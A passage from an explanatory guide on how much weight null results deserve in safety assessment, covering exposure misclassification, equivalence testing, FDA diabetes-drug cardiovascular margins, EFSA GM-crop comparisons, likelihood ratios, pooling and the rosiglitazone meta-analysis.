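The measured risk ratio is 1.72 divided by 1.16, or about 1.5 instead of the true 2.0. Because of the same error, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.26 in these records, so an interval with an upper limit of 1.26 would exclude only true ratios above 1.5.

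Researchers often argue that errors in exposure records could only have hidden an effect. This is true on average when there are just two exposure categories, the records are better than guesswork, and the errors are equally common in people who fall ill and people who stay well. Even then, a single study can overestimate the effect by chance.

Errors that depend on illness can push the ratio in either direction. Suppose researchers instead asked the same people about past exposure, and those who had fallen ill remembered 80% of exposures while the others remembered 60%. A harmless chemical would then seem to raise the odds of illness by about 35%. If illness impaired memory, so that the sick reported only 40% of exposures, the true doubling would appear as an odds ratio of about 0.94.

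When a study uses three or more exposure categories, errors in recording exposure can create a false effect even if they are unrelated to illness. If a chemical is dangerous only at high doses and the records place some highly exposed people in the low-dose group, low doses will look harmful. For these reasons, IARC now tells reviewers to consider the direction and size of a bias as well as whether one is present.

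### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Danish researchers used telephone companies' subscription lists from 1982 to 1995 and followed the subscribers through national cancer registries, so the study didn't depend on volunteers or on anyone's memory. Patrizia Frei and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2011 that they found no overall increase in brain tumours among 358,403 subscribers over 3.8 million person-years of follow-up.

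However, the lists did not name the users of about 200,000 company subscriptions, so the researchers left these people in the comparison group, although they were probably among the heaviest users. That group also included people who first subscribed after 1995. Some private subscribers rarely used their phones.

The company users alone would not have hidden a large effect. If they made up a tenth of the comparison group and phone use doubled the risk of a tumour, the group's risk would rise by 10%, and the measured risk ratio would be 2.0 divided by 1.1, or 1.8. Later subscribers could have hidden more of the effect. If they brought the share of users in the comparison group to 80%, the ratio would fall to 1.1. This is a worst case, because many later subscribers had used phones too briefly for a slow-growing tumour to appear.

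COSMOS was a later, redesigned cohort study in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Its researchers recruited volunteers between 2007 and 2012, asked about their past phone use, and used operators' records to correct the estimates of call time. Almost everyone had a phone by then, so they could compare heavier users with lighter ones. Maria Feychting and colleagues published the results in *Environment International* in 2024. Among the 264,574 participants, there were 149 cases of glioma, the most common type of malignant brain tumour, over a median follow-up of seven years.

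| Glioma comparison | Ratio and 95% interval | Excludes at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Danish men, subscribers for 10 years or more | 1.04 (0.85 to 1.26) | A rise of more than 26% |
| Danish women, subscribers for 10 years or more | 1.04 (0.56 to 1.95) | A rise of more than 95% |
| COSMOS, more than 15 years of use | 0.97 (0.62 to 1.52) | A rise of more than 52% |
| COSMOS, top tenth by call time | 1.07 (0.62 to 1.86) | A rise of more than 86% |

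The study with the cruder exposure data has the narrowest interval. If the Danish records were as inaccurate as those in the invented example, the result for men would exclude only a rise of more than 50%, about the same as COSMOS. COSMOS measured exposure better but had few tumours, so it cannot rule out a sizeable increase among the heaviest users. It estimated a ratio of 1.00 for each extra 100 hours of calls (0.98 to 1.02). The small increase at the upper end would compound to nearly 50% over 1,900 hours if risk rose steadily with use. Together the cohorts are good evidence against a doubling of glioma risk from ordinary use over 10 to 15 years, but weaker evidence against a rise of a third in the heaviest users or harm that takes 30 years to appear.

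### Healthy workers and missing participants

People who are seriously ill are less likely to get or keep a job, so workers usually have lower death rates than the general population. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker effect, and it can hide a harm completely. Suppose that 100 in 10,000 people in the general population die each year, and that 80 in 10,000 workers at a factory would die without exposure to a harmful solvent. If the solvent raised the workers' death rate by 20%, 96 in 10,000 would die. Their death rate would still be only 0.96 times that of the general population, so the solvent would seem slightly protective.

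Comparing the exposed workers with workers in a similar but unexposed job would give the correct ratio of 1.2, but it would not remove a related bias, in which workers who start to feel ill leave early or move to cleaner jobs. The workers with the longest exposure are then those who tolerated it best, so the risk may seem to fall as exposure rises. The healthy-worker effect is usually weaker for cancer than for heart or lung disease, because most cancers cause few signs at the time of hiring.

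Dropouts can also hide harm. Suppose a hypothetical trial follows 1,000 users of a substance and 1,000 non-users, and 150 users and 100 non-users fall ill. If 50 of the sick users drop out before anyone records their illness, the researchers count 100 cases among the remaining 950 users, and the risk ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.05. Because this can happen when the trial loses only 2.5% of its participants overall, an evaluator needs the dropout rate in each group and the reasons people left.

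### Signs to look for in a report

| Flaw | Sign in the report |
|---|---|
| No positive control | The methods list only untreated or placebo groups, and the report cites no similar study that detected a known harm |
| Uninformative positive control | The control responded only at a very high dose, or only in one sex or one arm of the study |
| Wrong endpoint | The suspected harm is missing from the list of measurements, or appears only within a broad total such as "all cancers" |
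| Follow-up too short | The report gives average follow-up or total person-years but not the number of people followed beyond the likely delay |
| Wrong species or population | The report does not justify the choice of animal, or the trial excluded pregnant women, children or sick people who will be exposed |
| Little contrast in exposure | The report gives no measured exposure for the comparison group, or the two groups' ranges largely overlap |
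| Misclassified exposure | A job title, address or subscription stands in for exposure, and nobody checked it against measurements |
| Healthy-worker effect | The comparison group is the general population, and workers have fewer deaths from almost every cause |
| Selective loss | The report gives only a total dropout rate, or the numbers in its tables shrink more in one group than in the other |

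## Set a margin and test for safety directly

A well-designed study can still wrongly find "no difference", because an ordinary significance test limits how often researchers report an effect that isn't there but doesn't limit how often they miss a real harm. If a substance is harmless, a researcher who uses the 5% threshold will wrongly report an effect about 5% of the time.

For a safety assessor, missing a harm is usually a worse mistake than raising a false alarm. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) argues this for genetically modified (GM) crops.

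When toxicologists compare several doses with one control group, they often use Dunnett's test, which requires stronger evidence at each dose to keep false alarms rare across the whole set of comparisons. Hothorn (2014) points out in *Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays* that this precaution makes toxicologists more likely to miss real harms.

### Reversing the hypotheses

An equivalence test reverses the usual assumption of no difference. It assumes that two groups differ by at least the equivalence margin, the largest difference that assessors will accept as harmless, and researchers need data that reject this assumption. A study with too little data can't reject it, so the study fails to show equivalence.

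A non-inferiority test does the same in one direction only. It suits a question such as whether a drug causes more heart attacks, where a decrease would not be a concern. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses one in some tests on aquatic organisms. According to Hothorn, the tolerable threshold is 75% of the response in the controls, so a laboratory has to show that the response falls by less than a quarter.

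Assessors should choose the margin in advance and on the basis of its consequences, as they do the smallest harm of concern. *baymedr*, a paper on statistical software for these designs, says the choice is not a statistical question and leaves it to experts in the field or to regulators. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force. If earlier work suggests that a change of 0.3 pH units could explain the loss, they would set the margin at 0.1 units, well below that change.

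The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One tests whether the difference is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower margin. If both p values are below 0.05, the groups count as equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate at its own end. Regulators who want stronger evidence can require a 95% interval.

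The report should give the margin, the reason for it and the interval, whether or not the study passed. It should also name the outcomes that failed. EFSA criticised the claim of overall equivalence in a 2005 study of a GM crop, in which calcium, iron and vitamin E were among the outcomes that failed.

### One dataset, two answers

In an invented trial, 25 people take a new sweetener and 25 take a placebo. Average blood pressure is 1.5 mm Hg higher in the sweetener group, and the standard deviation in each group is 8 mm Hg. The assessors had set a margin of 4 mm Hg in either direction.

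The standard error of the difference is 8 × √(2/25), or 2.26 mm Hg. An ordinary test divides 1.5 by 2.26 and gives a p value of 0.51, so many researchers would report "no difference". For the equivalence test, the result is 5.5 mm Hg from the lower margin, which gives a p value of 0.009, and 2.5 mm Hg from the upper margin, which gives 0.14. We can't rule out a rise of 4 mm Hg, so the trial fails the equivalence test.

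The table shows what happens if larger trials find exactly the same difference and spread.

| People per group | Ordinary p value | 90% interval, mm Hg | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.51 | −2.3 to 5.3 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 100 | 0.19 | −0.4 to 3.4 | No significant difference | Passes |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Significant difference | Passes |

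Only the smallest trial fails to rule out a rise of 4 mm Hg, even though it has the highest p value. The largest trial shows that the sweetener raises blood pressure, but by less than the margin the assessors had set. Tomek and colleagues give a similar example with heart rates in two small groups. The p value for a difference is 0.28, but the data don't show that the rates are equivalent to within 3 beats per minute.

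If the sweetener raised blood pressure by 4 mm Hg, an ordinary test with 25 people per group would miss the effect about 60% of the time. The equivalence test would wrongly pass the sweetener at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. With five people per group and the same spread, the 90% interval would extend 9.4 mm Hg each way, so the sweetener would fail the equivalence test even if the two groups had identical averages. Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of passing a sweetener with no effect would need about 70 people per group.

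### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

In 2008, the FDA asked every company developing a drug for type 2 diabetes for this kind of evidence. People with the disease already have a high risk of heart attacks and strokes, and a meta-analysis had raised concern that the widely used drug rosiglitazone increased that risk (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two margins for the ratio of cardiovascular events between patients on the new drug and the comparison group. Before applying for approval, a company should show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

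FDA also wanted companies to design trials that could reveal harm, by including older and sicker patients, following people for longer than the usual three to six months, and having an independent committee judge each suspected event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. It warned that an upper end below 1.8 would not always be enough. An estimate of 1.5, for example, would not be reassuring, because the lower end of the interval would then be about 1.25 and the trial would have shown harm.

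The gap between the two margins is large in practice. If a drug has no effect on risk and the groups are equal in size, the number of events that gives a 90% chance of passing is roughly:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln margin)²

That comes to about 120 events for a margin of 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. If 2% of patients had an event each year, 610 events would take about 30,000 patient-years.

Companies completed many such trials. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) reports that none found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which result from a blocked blood supply, and that some found a lower risk of cardiovascular events. One of these, which Bernard Zinman and colleagues published in 2015, was designed to exclude harm but found a benefit, with a ratio of 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) for patients on empagliflozin.

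Meeting a limit on ischaemic events does not rule out other heart problems. Benjamin Scirica and colleagues reported in 2013 that saxagliptin easily met the 1.3 limit, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined. But patients on the drug were hospitalised for heart failure more often (1.27, 1.07 to 1.51).

### Why the agency changed course

In October 2018, FDA asked its advisers to discuss the two limits and whether findings for one drug should apply to others in its class. The advisers still wanted enough safety data before approval, including data on heart problems not caused by clogged arteries. But they thought FDA should require later trials when a drug's own development showed signs of risk, rather than routinely from every company.

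In March 2020 FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed minimum numbers of patients instead. In the draft, FDA asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in the main pre-approval trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. It also asks for at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have cardiovascular or chronic kidney disease. If there is a specific concern, FDA can still ask a company to collect enough events to exclude a meaningful risk.

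The new minimums guarantee less than the old limits did. Suppose 1% of patients have a cardiovascular event each year, and the treated and comparison groups each have 4,000 patient-years of follow-up. There would be about 40 events in each group, and the interval for a harmless drug would reach about 1.55, which would satisfy the old limit for approval but not the stricter one. FDA's change is reasonable for drugs that closely resemble those already tested, but the earlier trials provide much weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way.

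### Natural variation as the margin for GM crops

Regulators of GM crops had no obvious margin for judging whether genetic modification had accidentally changed a crop's composition, because for most nutrients nobody had worked out how large a change would matter. Some researchers allowed 20% either way, citing a standard for generic drugs that requires their average level in the blood to be between 80% and 125% of the original drug's. EFSA found little justification for using those figures outside pharmacology.

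EFSA's solution uses the variation among conventional crops. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, 2011) describes the method in detail. Companies grow three kinds of plant in the same field trials: the GM crop, a closely related non-GM counterpart, and several commercial varieties that people have long eaten safely. An ordinary test compares the GM crop with its counterpart. An equivalence test then compares the GM crop with the commercial varieties, with limits based on how much those varieties differ from one another.

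In the invented examples below, the commercial varieties put the limits for a nutrient at 30 and 70 units.

| Category | GM crop's average and 90% interval | EFSA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| I | 58 (54 to 62) | Equivalent |
| II | 64 (56 to 72) | Equivalence more likely than not; may need further evaluation |
| III | 73 (66 to 80) | Equivalence less likely than not; needs further evaluation |
| IV | 80 (75 to 85) | Not equivalent; needs further evaluation |

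If the non-GM counterpart averaged 50 units, the crop in category I would differ significantly from it and still be within the normal range.

The method is still in use. *Assessment of genetically modified soybean MON 94313 × MON 89788*, an EFSA opinion, reports a statistical analysis of 65 constituents. In GM soybean not sprayed with its intended herbicides, 14 constituents differed significantly from the counterpart. EFSA's difference test has a 10% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce six or seven differences, and some of the 14 are probably real. Twelve fell into category I or II. For the other two, methionine and lectins, the commercial varieties varied too little to set a limit, so there was no equivalence test.

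The opinion's summary counts categories I and II together, but a category II result is inconclusive because its interval includes values outside the limits. Readers need to know how many of the 12 passed.

Critics have also objected to setting new limits for each study. In *Comments on the paper "A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences"*, Ward and colleagues argued for common limits, preferably from historical data. The method's defenders replied that historical databases mix differences between varieties with differences in soil and weather. EFSA expects historical limits to be wider for this reason, so a crop would pass more easily. But limits from a single study are uncertain, especially when it includes few varieties. Van der Voet (2019), in *Safety assessment of GMOs*, acknowledges that the standard method treats these limits as exact and recommends including their uncertainty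 in the test.

Another criticism, from Jiang and colleagues, is that the equivalence test often reveals little about the inserted trait, since a GM crop may resemble or differ from commercial varieties because of its parent plants. This is true when the equivalence test is used alone, which is a good reason to keep the comparison with the counterpart as well.

Natural variation is also an imperfect guide to harm. A crop outside the usual range may be safe, and a constituent that differs widely between varieties gets a wide margin even if large changes in it are harmful. EFSA therefore wants scientists to check that the calculated limits make biological or toxicological sense.

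### Margins that are too easy to meet

Researchers may choose a margin because their study can meet it. Van der Voet describes an Irish field trial of blight-resistant potatoes in which researchers accepted up to a twofold change in the numbers of other organisms in the field. They used wider limits where they counted fewer than ten. This is understandable because small counts are very imprecise, but it meant they applied the most lenient margin to the organisms on which they had the least data.

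The 1.8 limit for diabetes drugs looks like a similar compromise, since ruling it out took only a fifth as many events as ruling out 1.3. The FDA made it more defensible by treating it as provisional and requiring the stricter test later. When researchers can't collect enough data to test the right margin, they should keep that margin and report an inconclusive result. If experts disagree about the margin, EFSA suggests showing the results for several. It also warns that limits chosen after looking at the data are valid only for future experiments.

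Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new drug has to meet the 1.3 limit against the previous one. A drug that is 10% riskier than its predecessor has about an even chance of passing a trial with 610 events. After three steps like this, patients would be taking a drug 33% riskier than the original, which is more than the margin was meant to allow. Comparing every new product with the same fixed standard prevents this. EFSA does so by requiring comparison with non-GM varieties that have a history of safe use, so an approved GM crop can't become the standard for the next one. Comparing each drug with a placebo has the same effect.

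### Who pays for the proof

Equivalence tests usually need larger studies. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a paper on GM crops and wildlife, describes this as an advantage because it makes those who want to claim safety responsible for running good experiments. The increase in size is sometimes small. According to EFSA, adding commercial varieties to a GM crop trial takes few extra plots, since they can replace some of the plots of the GM crop and its conventional counterpart.

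Regulators can also reduce the cost once they have enough experience. The minutes of EFSA's *179th Panel Plenary meeting* (2026) record that its expert panel adopted a statement in June 2026 on crops that combine several GM traits. Seed World's *EFSA Opinion Could Streamline Stacked GM Crops* reports that comparative field trials may not always be necessary when the panel has already assessed the traits. Like FDA's change of course, skipping these trials saves money where earlier products are a good guide to new ones, but the assessor then relies on that resemblance instead of testing it.

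### Careless studies that pass

Equivalence tests protect against random noise, because noise widens the confidence interval, but not against errors that make two groups more alike. Carelessness that causes such errors can help a trial pass an equivalence test, so researchers have less reason to prevent them than in a trial meant to show a benefit.

The sweetener trial with 100 people per group passed with a difference of 1.5 mm Hg. But if half of the sweetener group never took it and a quarter of the placebo group bought it elsewhere and took it, the share of people taking the sweetener would differ by only 25 percentage points between the groups. If the sweetener affects everyone who takes it equally, a difference of 1.5 mm Hg between the groups would then imply a rise of 6 mm Hg in the people who took it, well above the margin.

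False diagnoses have a similar effect. If a drug raised the number of heart attacks from 100 to 140, and doctors wrongly diagnosed another 100 in each group, the ratio would fall from 1.4 to 1.2. This is one reason the FDA insists on an independent committee to judge each event.

Evaluators therefore need separate evidence of assay sensitivity and of what each participant actually took. They can also shrink the margin to match the difference in exposure. If the share of people taking the sweetener differs by 25 percentage points between the groups, a rise of 4 mm Hg in those who take it would appear as a difference of only 1 mm Hg between the groups. The trial would fail to meet a margin of 1 because its interval reaches 3.4. Meeting that margin would take about 1,100 people per group instead of 70, so making sure that people took what the researchers gave them would be far cheaper.

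## Judge how much null results count, singly and together

An equivalence test gives a pass or a fail for one study. An evaluator also needs to know how much that study should change the estimated probability of harm, and what to conclude when five or ten studies have all failed to find harm.

Two well-known principles seem to conflict on whether a null result is evidence against harm. One is the title of Altman and Bland's 1995 note, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The other, from probability theory, is that if observing something would support a hypothesis, failing to observe it must count against that hypothesis, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a passage quoted by Econlib. Suppose the probability that a substance causes cancer is 20%, and finding tumours in a rat study would raise it to 60%. The 20% is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted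 by how likely each result is, so finding no tumours must lower the probability below 20%.

That argument is correct, but it gives only the direction of the change. Someone who doesn't see a friend in a small room can conclude that the friend isn't there, but in a full stadium they would learn almost nothing. The non-significant result in Altman and Bland's octreotide trial was similarly uninformative, because it was about equally likely whether or not the treatments differed. Their slogan is good advice about such studies, but it doesn't apply to a study that would probably have found the harm if it existed.

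In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024), Brewer objects to the argument from probability that scientists who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding it. He defends the practice because it prompts them to investigate related assumptions. His objection doesn't refute the argument, which allows for weak evidence as well as strong. But his point also applies to safety studies, where an unexpected null result is a good reason to check whether the test worked.

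### The likelihood ratio of a null result

A likelihood ratio shows how far a null result should move the evaluator. It is the probability of the result if the harm exists, divided by its probability if it does not. If a study has 30% power to detect a harm of a stated size and that harm exists, the chance of a non-significant result is 70%. If there is no harm and the researchers use the usual 5% threshold, the chance is 95%. So:

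likelihood ratio = (1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74

The evaluator converts the starting probability of harm to odds, then multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). Multiplying by 0.74 gives odds of 0.185, which is a probability of about 16%.

| Power | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm after a null result, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
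| 5% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 12% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

A study's likelihood ratio, like its power, depends on the size of the harm. When no cases occur, and the harm never happens without the exposure, the ratio is the chance of seeing no cases if the harm exists. In the earlier liver failure example, that chance was 74% for a true rate of 1 in 10,000, so the ratio is 0.74, the same as for a study with 30% power.

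The formula also assumes that the study worked. Suppose a study has a nominal power of 90%, but an evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that it couldn't have shown the harm, perhaps because its exposure records were useless. If the harm exists, the chance of a significant result is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.46.

### Sober's likelihoods and Mayo's severe tests

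The philosopher Elliott Sober treats evidence as a comparison between two hypotheses. An observation favours whichever one made it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. A *Critical Notice* of his book *Evidence and Evolution* also stresses that scientists can test a theory only against a rival. In a 2009 paper, Sober applies this to fossils. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one must favour separate ancestry. But that evidence is weak if fossils are so rare that nobody would expect to find one under either hypothesis.

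Sober also invokes the principle of total evidence, which requires us to use the fullest available description of what we observed. "Not significant" is a poor description. The earlier hypothetical trials A and B each had 2,300 users and 2,300 non-users, had 80% power to detect a doubling of risk, and found no significant difference. Based on that description, the formula above gives both trials a likelihood ratio of 0.21, but the actual counts give very different ratios.

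| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among users and non-users | 23 and 23 | 36 and 23 |
| Likelihood ratio for a doubling, from "not significant" alone | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood ratio for a doubling, from the counts | 0.06 | 2.7 |
| Severity of the test of "less than a doubling" | 99% | 82% |

Trial B is a null result that favours a doubling of risk over no effect.

The last row uses an idea from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. She holds that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have given results less favorable to the claim if it were false. Here the claim is that the substance less than doubles the risk. The severity of the test is the probability that, if the true ratio were 2, a trial would have found a higher ratio than this one did.

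The 82% for trial B is compatible with the likelihood ratio of 2.7 because the likelihood ratio compares a doubling with no effect, while the severity concerns every ratio below 2, including 1.6, which fits trial B best.

Sober and Mayo agree that a null result means little if the study would probably have produced it even if the harm were real. Both also require the evaluator to specify a size of harm. They disagree about whether results that didn't occur should count. Sober's ratio uses only the probability of the observed counts, whereas Mayo adds up the probabilities of all the higher ratios the trial might have produced, because she wants to know how often the procedure would mislead.

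A company might check its data every month and end the trial as soon as the substance looks safe. On a strict likelihood view, the final counts are as strong evidence as the same counts from a trial of fixed length. Mayo would treat them as weaker evidence of safety, because each check is another chance for a harmful substance to look safe. Defenders of likelihood can reply that repeated checks rarely produce strong misleading evidence. If the substance doubles the risk, the chance that the data will ever favour "no effect" over a doubled risk by 100 to 1 is at most 1%, however often the company checks.

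That reply doesn't help if the company measures 20 outcomes and publishes only the most reassuring one. An evaluator who knows about the other 19 can include them in the calculation, but one who doesn't should ask how the company chose what to report, as Mayo would.

### How strongly null trials favour "no effect"

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (2023), calculated likelihood ratios for 169 non-significant main results from 130 trials. Six leading medical journals had published the trials in 2021. For each result, they compared "no effect" with the benefit that the investigators had assumed when they chose the sample size. They put "no effect" on top of the ratio, so here high numbers favour no effect:

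ln(likelihood ratio) = A²/2 − zA

In this formula, z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, and A is the assumed effect divided by the same standard error. Effects measured as ratios, such as risk ratios, go in as logarithms.

The median likelihood ratio was 116. It exceeded 10 for 69% of the results, 100 for 52% and 1,000 for 30%, while 9% of the results favoured the treatment. The p values were a poor guide to the likelihood ratios, with a rank correlation of only 0.16. Many null trials of treatments are therefore much more informative than "no significant difference" suggests.

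The likelihood ratios depend heavily on the assumed benefit. In a trial of celecoxib for colon cancer, the hazard ratio (a risk ratio that takes account of timing) was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.03. A trial of a monitoring method for heart failure found almost the same hazard ratio, 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05). The likelihood ratio was about 1 for the cancer trial but 9.6 for the heart trial, because the heart investigators had assumed a larger benefit (a hazard ratio of 0.70 instead of 0.79). Assuming 0.79 would have given them a likelihood ratio of about 0.75, slightly in favour of the treatment. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that investigators may exaggerate the expected benefit to justify a smaller trial, and they suggest that readers substitute their own assumed effect.

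The highest ratio, for a trial of omega-3 supplements and depression, was 10¹⁴⁶. Nobody should be that confident in any trial, because the chance of a serious mistake in the data is far greater than 1 in 10¹⁴⁶.

These findings don't apply to side effects. Investigators usually recruit enough patients to detect a benefit in the main outcome. If a trial has 90% power for that outcome and the two groups have identical results, the formula gives about 190 to 1 in favour of no effect. For a side effect that the same trial had only 30% power to detect, identical results would give 2.8 to 1.

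### Choosing a prior when no events have occurred

A likelihood ratio changes a starting probability, or prior, but can't supply one. The choice of prior matters most when nobody has been harmed yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes a contrast agent for X-rays that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 1.8% on its reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's rate. The table shows what three priors imply. The first two are from the paper and the third is invented.

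| Prior for the new agent's risk | Expected risk after 167 patients | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Averages the old agent's 0.15%, with the weight of 28 patients | 0.022% | 0.11% |
| Averages 0.15%, with the weight of 1,000 patients | 0.13% | 0.33% |

The first prior, though it looks neutral, gives an even chance that the new agent will injure more than half of all patients, which no radiologist would believe. The second has a more realistic average, but it implies, before anyone has used the agent, a roughly two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million. That is why the expected risk falls sevenfold after 167 patients without a reaction, even though the old agent would also have had a 78% chance of causing none in that many patients.

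The paper's warning that caution can backfire came from a real case. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of its authors, was the first of about 13,000 babies to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. If her doctors had used the upper bound on the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of that rate. An evaluator should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately and show the conclusion under several priors, including one that a critic of the substance would accept.

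### Five null results that add up to a harm

Suppose five studies of the same substance each find a risk ratio of 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.1 and a p value of 0.29. A reviewer who only counts how many results are significant would report that none of the five studies found a significant effect.

An analyst can instead pool the studies by averaging the logarithms of their risk ratios, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Each study here has a standard error of 0.246 on the log scale. Pooling all five divides that standard error by the square root of five, to 0.110. The pooled risk ratio is still 1.3, but its interval now runs from about 1.05 to 1.6, and the p value is 0.02.

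Counting the non-significant results and pooling the estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If the true ratio were 1.2, the smallest harm of concern used in earlier examples, each study would have had only an 11% chance of reaching significance. Five non-significant results together have a likelihood ratio of 0.70, which slightly lowers the probability of harm. Pooled, however, the five estimates favour a ratio of 1.2 over no effect by about 13 to 1.

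The pooled result leaves the size of the harm uncertain, since the rise could be 5% or 60%. Pooling may not rule out harm even when the studies look reassuring. If all five studies had found a ratio of exactly 1.0 with the same precision, the pooled interval would run from 0.81 to 1.24 and still include 1.2.

Pooling works best when the studies measure roughly the same effect. If their true effects vary, analysts need a method that allows for the variation, and this usually widens the interval. IARC (2019) tells its reviewers to judge pooled studies by the same quality standards as single ones, to look for reasons why their results differ, and to consider whether some studies went unpublished.

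### The rosiglitazone meta-analysis

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and published the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the trials were small and lasted less than a year. Many were unpublished, but the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had posted their results in an online register it had set up after a legal settlement over another drug.

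| Trials | Heart attacks, rosiglitazone and comparison groups | Odds ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 smaller trials combined | 44 and 22 | 1.45 (0.88 to 2.39) |
| DREAM, in people at risk of diabetes | 15 and 9 | 1.65 (0.74 to 3.68) |
| ADOPT, in recently diagnosed patients | 27 and 41 | 1.33 (0.80 to 2.21) |
| All 42 trials | 86 and 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |

None of the first three rows is statistically significant alone, but their combined result is. The analysts had to compare patients within each trial, because adding up the patients across trials hides the difference and gives a heart attack rate of about 0.6% in both groups. This happens because the comparison group in ADOPT was twice as large as the rosiglitazone group and contributed more than half of all the heart attacks in the comparison groups.

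Critics pointed out that the result depended on only 158 heart attacks. Few of the trials had set out to study heart disease, and many had no independent committee to check the diagnoses. Nissen and Wolski also left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease. George Diamond and colleagues reanalysed the data in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and found that other standard methods gave lower odds ratios that were no longer statistically significant. The estimates remained above 1, so the reanalysis showed that the evidence of harm was fragile but did not show that the drug was safe.

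RECORD, a GlaxoSmithKline trial designed to study cardiovascular outcomes, reported final results in 2009. Among 4,447 patients, the hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), compatible with both no effect and the 2007 estimate. Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone. Patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, which could have affected how they reported events.

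In 2010 European regulators suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after independent researchers had re-examined the RECORD data. In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues analyzed individual patient records from 33 trials in the BMJ and found more heart attacks than the company's summaries had listed. Their odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), so that result was still inconclusive after 13 years. For heart failure it was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09), which supports the finding of harm in RECORD. Nissen and Wolski were right to pool the trials, but pooling could not make up for poor records of who had a heart attack.

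### Why many null results may count as few

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the studies could not all have gone wrong in the same way. In an invented example, five studies with 90% power all fail to find a harm. If the studies are sound, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.11 to the fifth power, or about 0.00001, which would almost rule out the harm.

But if all five studies used the same blood test, and there is a 40% chance that the test can't distinguish exposed from unexposed people, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.40, hardly lower than the 0.46 for the first study alone. Even a hundred null studies with that test would not bring the ratio below 0.40. One more null study with the same power and a different, reliable test would reduce it to about 0.04.

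The number of publications can also exceed the number of studies. Researchers often publish several papers as they follow the same group of people for longer. IARC has its reviewers identify such papers to avoid counting one population several times.

Published null results are weaker evidence of safety when significant results are withheld. Suppose a company runs studies with 30% power and publishes every null result but only a third of the significant ones. If the substance is harmful, 87.5% of the published studies will be null, compared with 98.3% if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio of a published null result is therefore 0.89, instead of the 0.74 it would be if the company published everything. If the company never published a significant result, the ratio would be 1, and its published null results would provide no evidence about harm. Academic researchers often have the opposite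 incentive, because journals prefer positive findings. An evaluator needs to consider which results those running the studies had reason to withhold.

Funding can be a sign of both problems. In 2005 vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed animal studies of low doses of BPA and found that 94 of 104 government-funded studies reported effects, compared with none of 11 industry-funded studies. They also argued that some of the industry studies had used a rat strain insensitive to oestrogen, in which case those null results shared a flaw. The contrast doesn't show which group was right, since the government-funded laboratories may have found it easier to publish positive results.

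A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies. For results about harms, the ratio was 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93). The review called these results "similar", but the interval is too wide to show whether they were. Industry funding is therefore a reason to check the design and look for missing studies, but not to ignore a null result from a sound study.

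### What IARC requires before it suggests a lack of cancer risk

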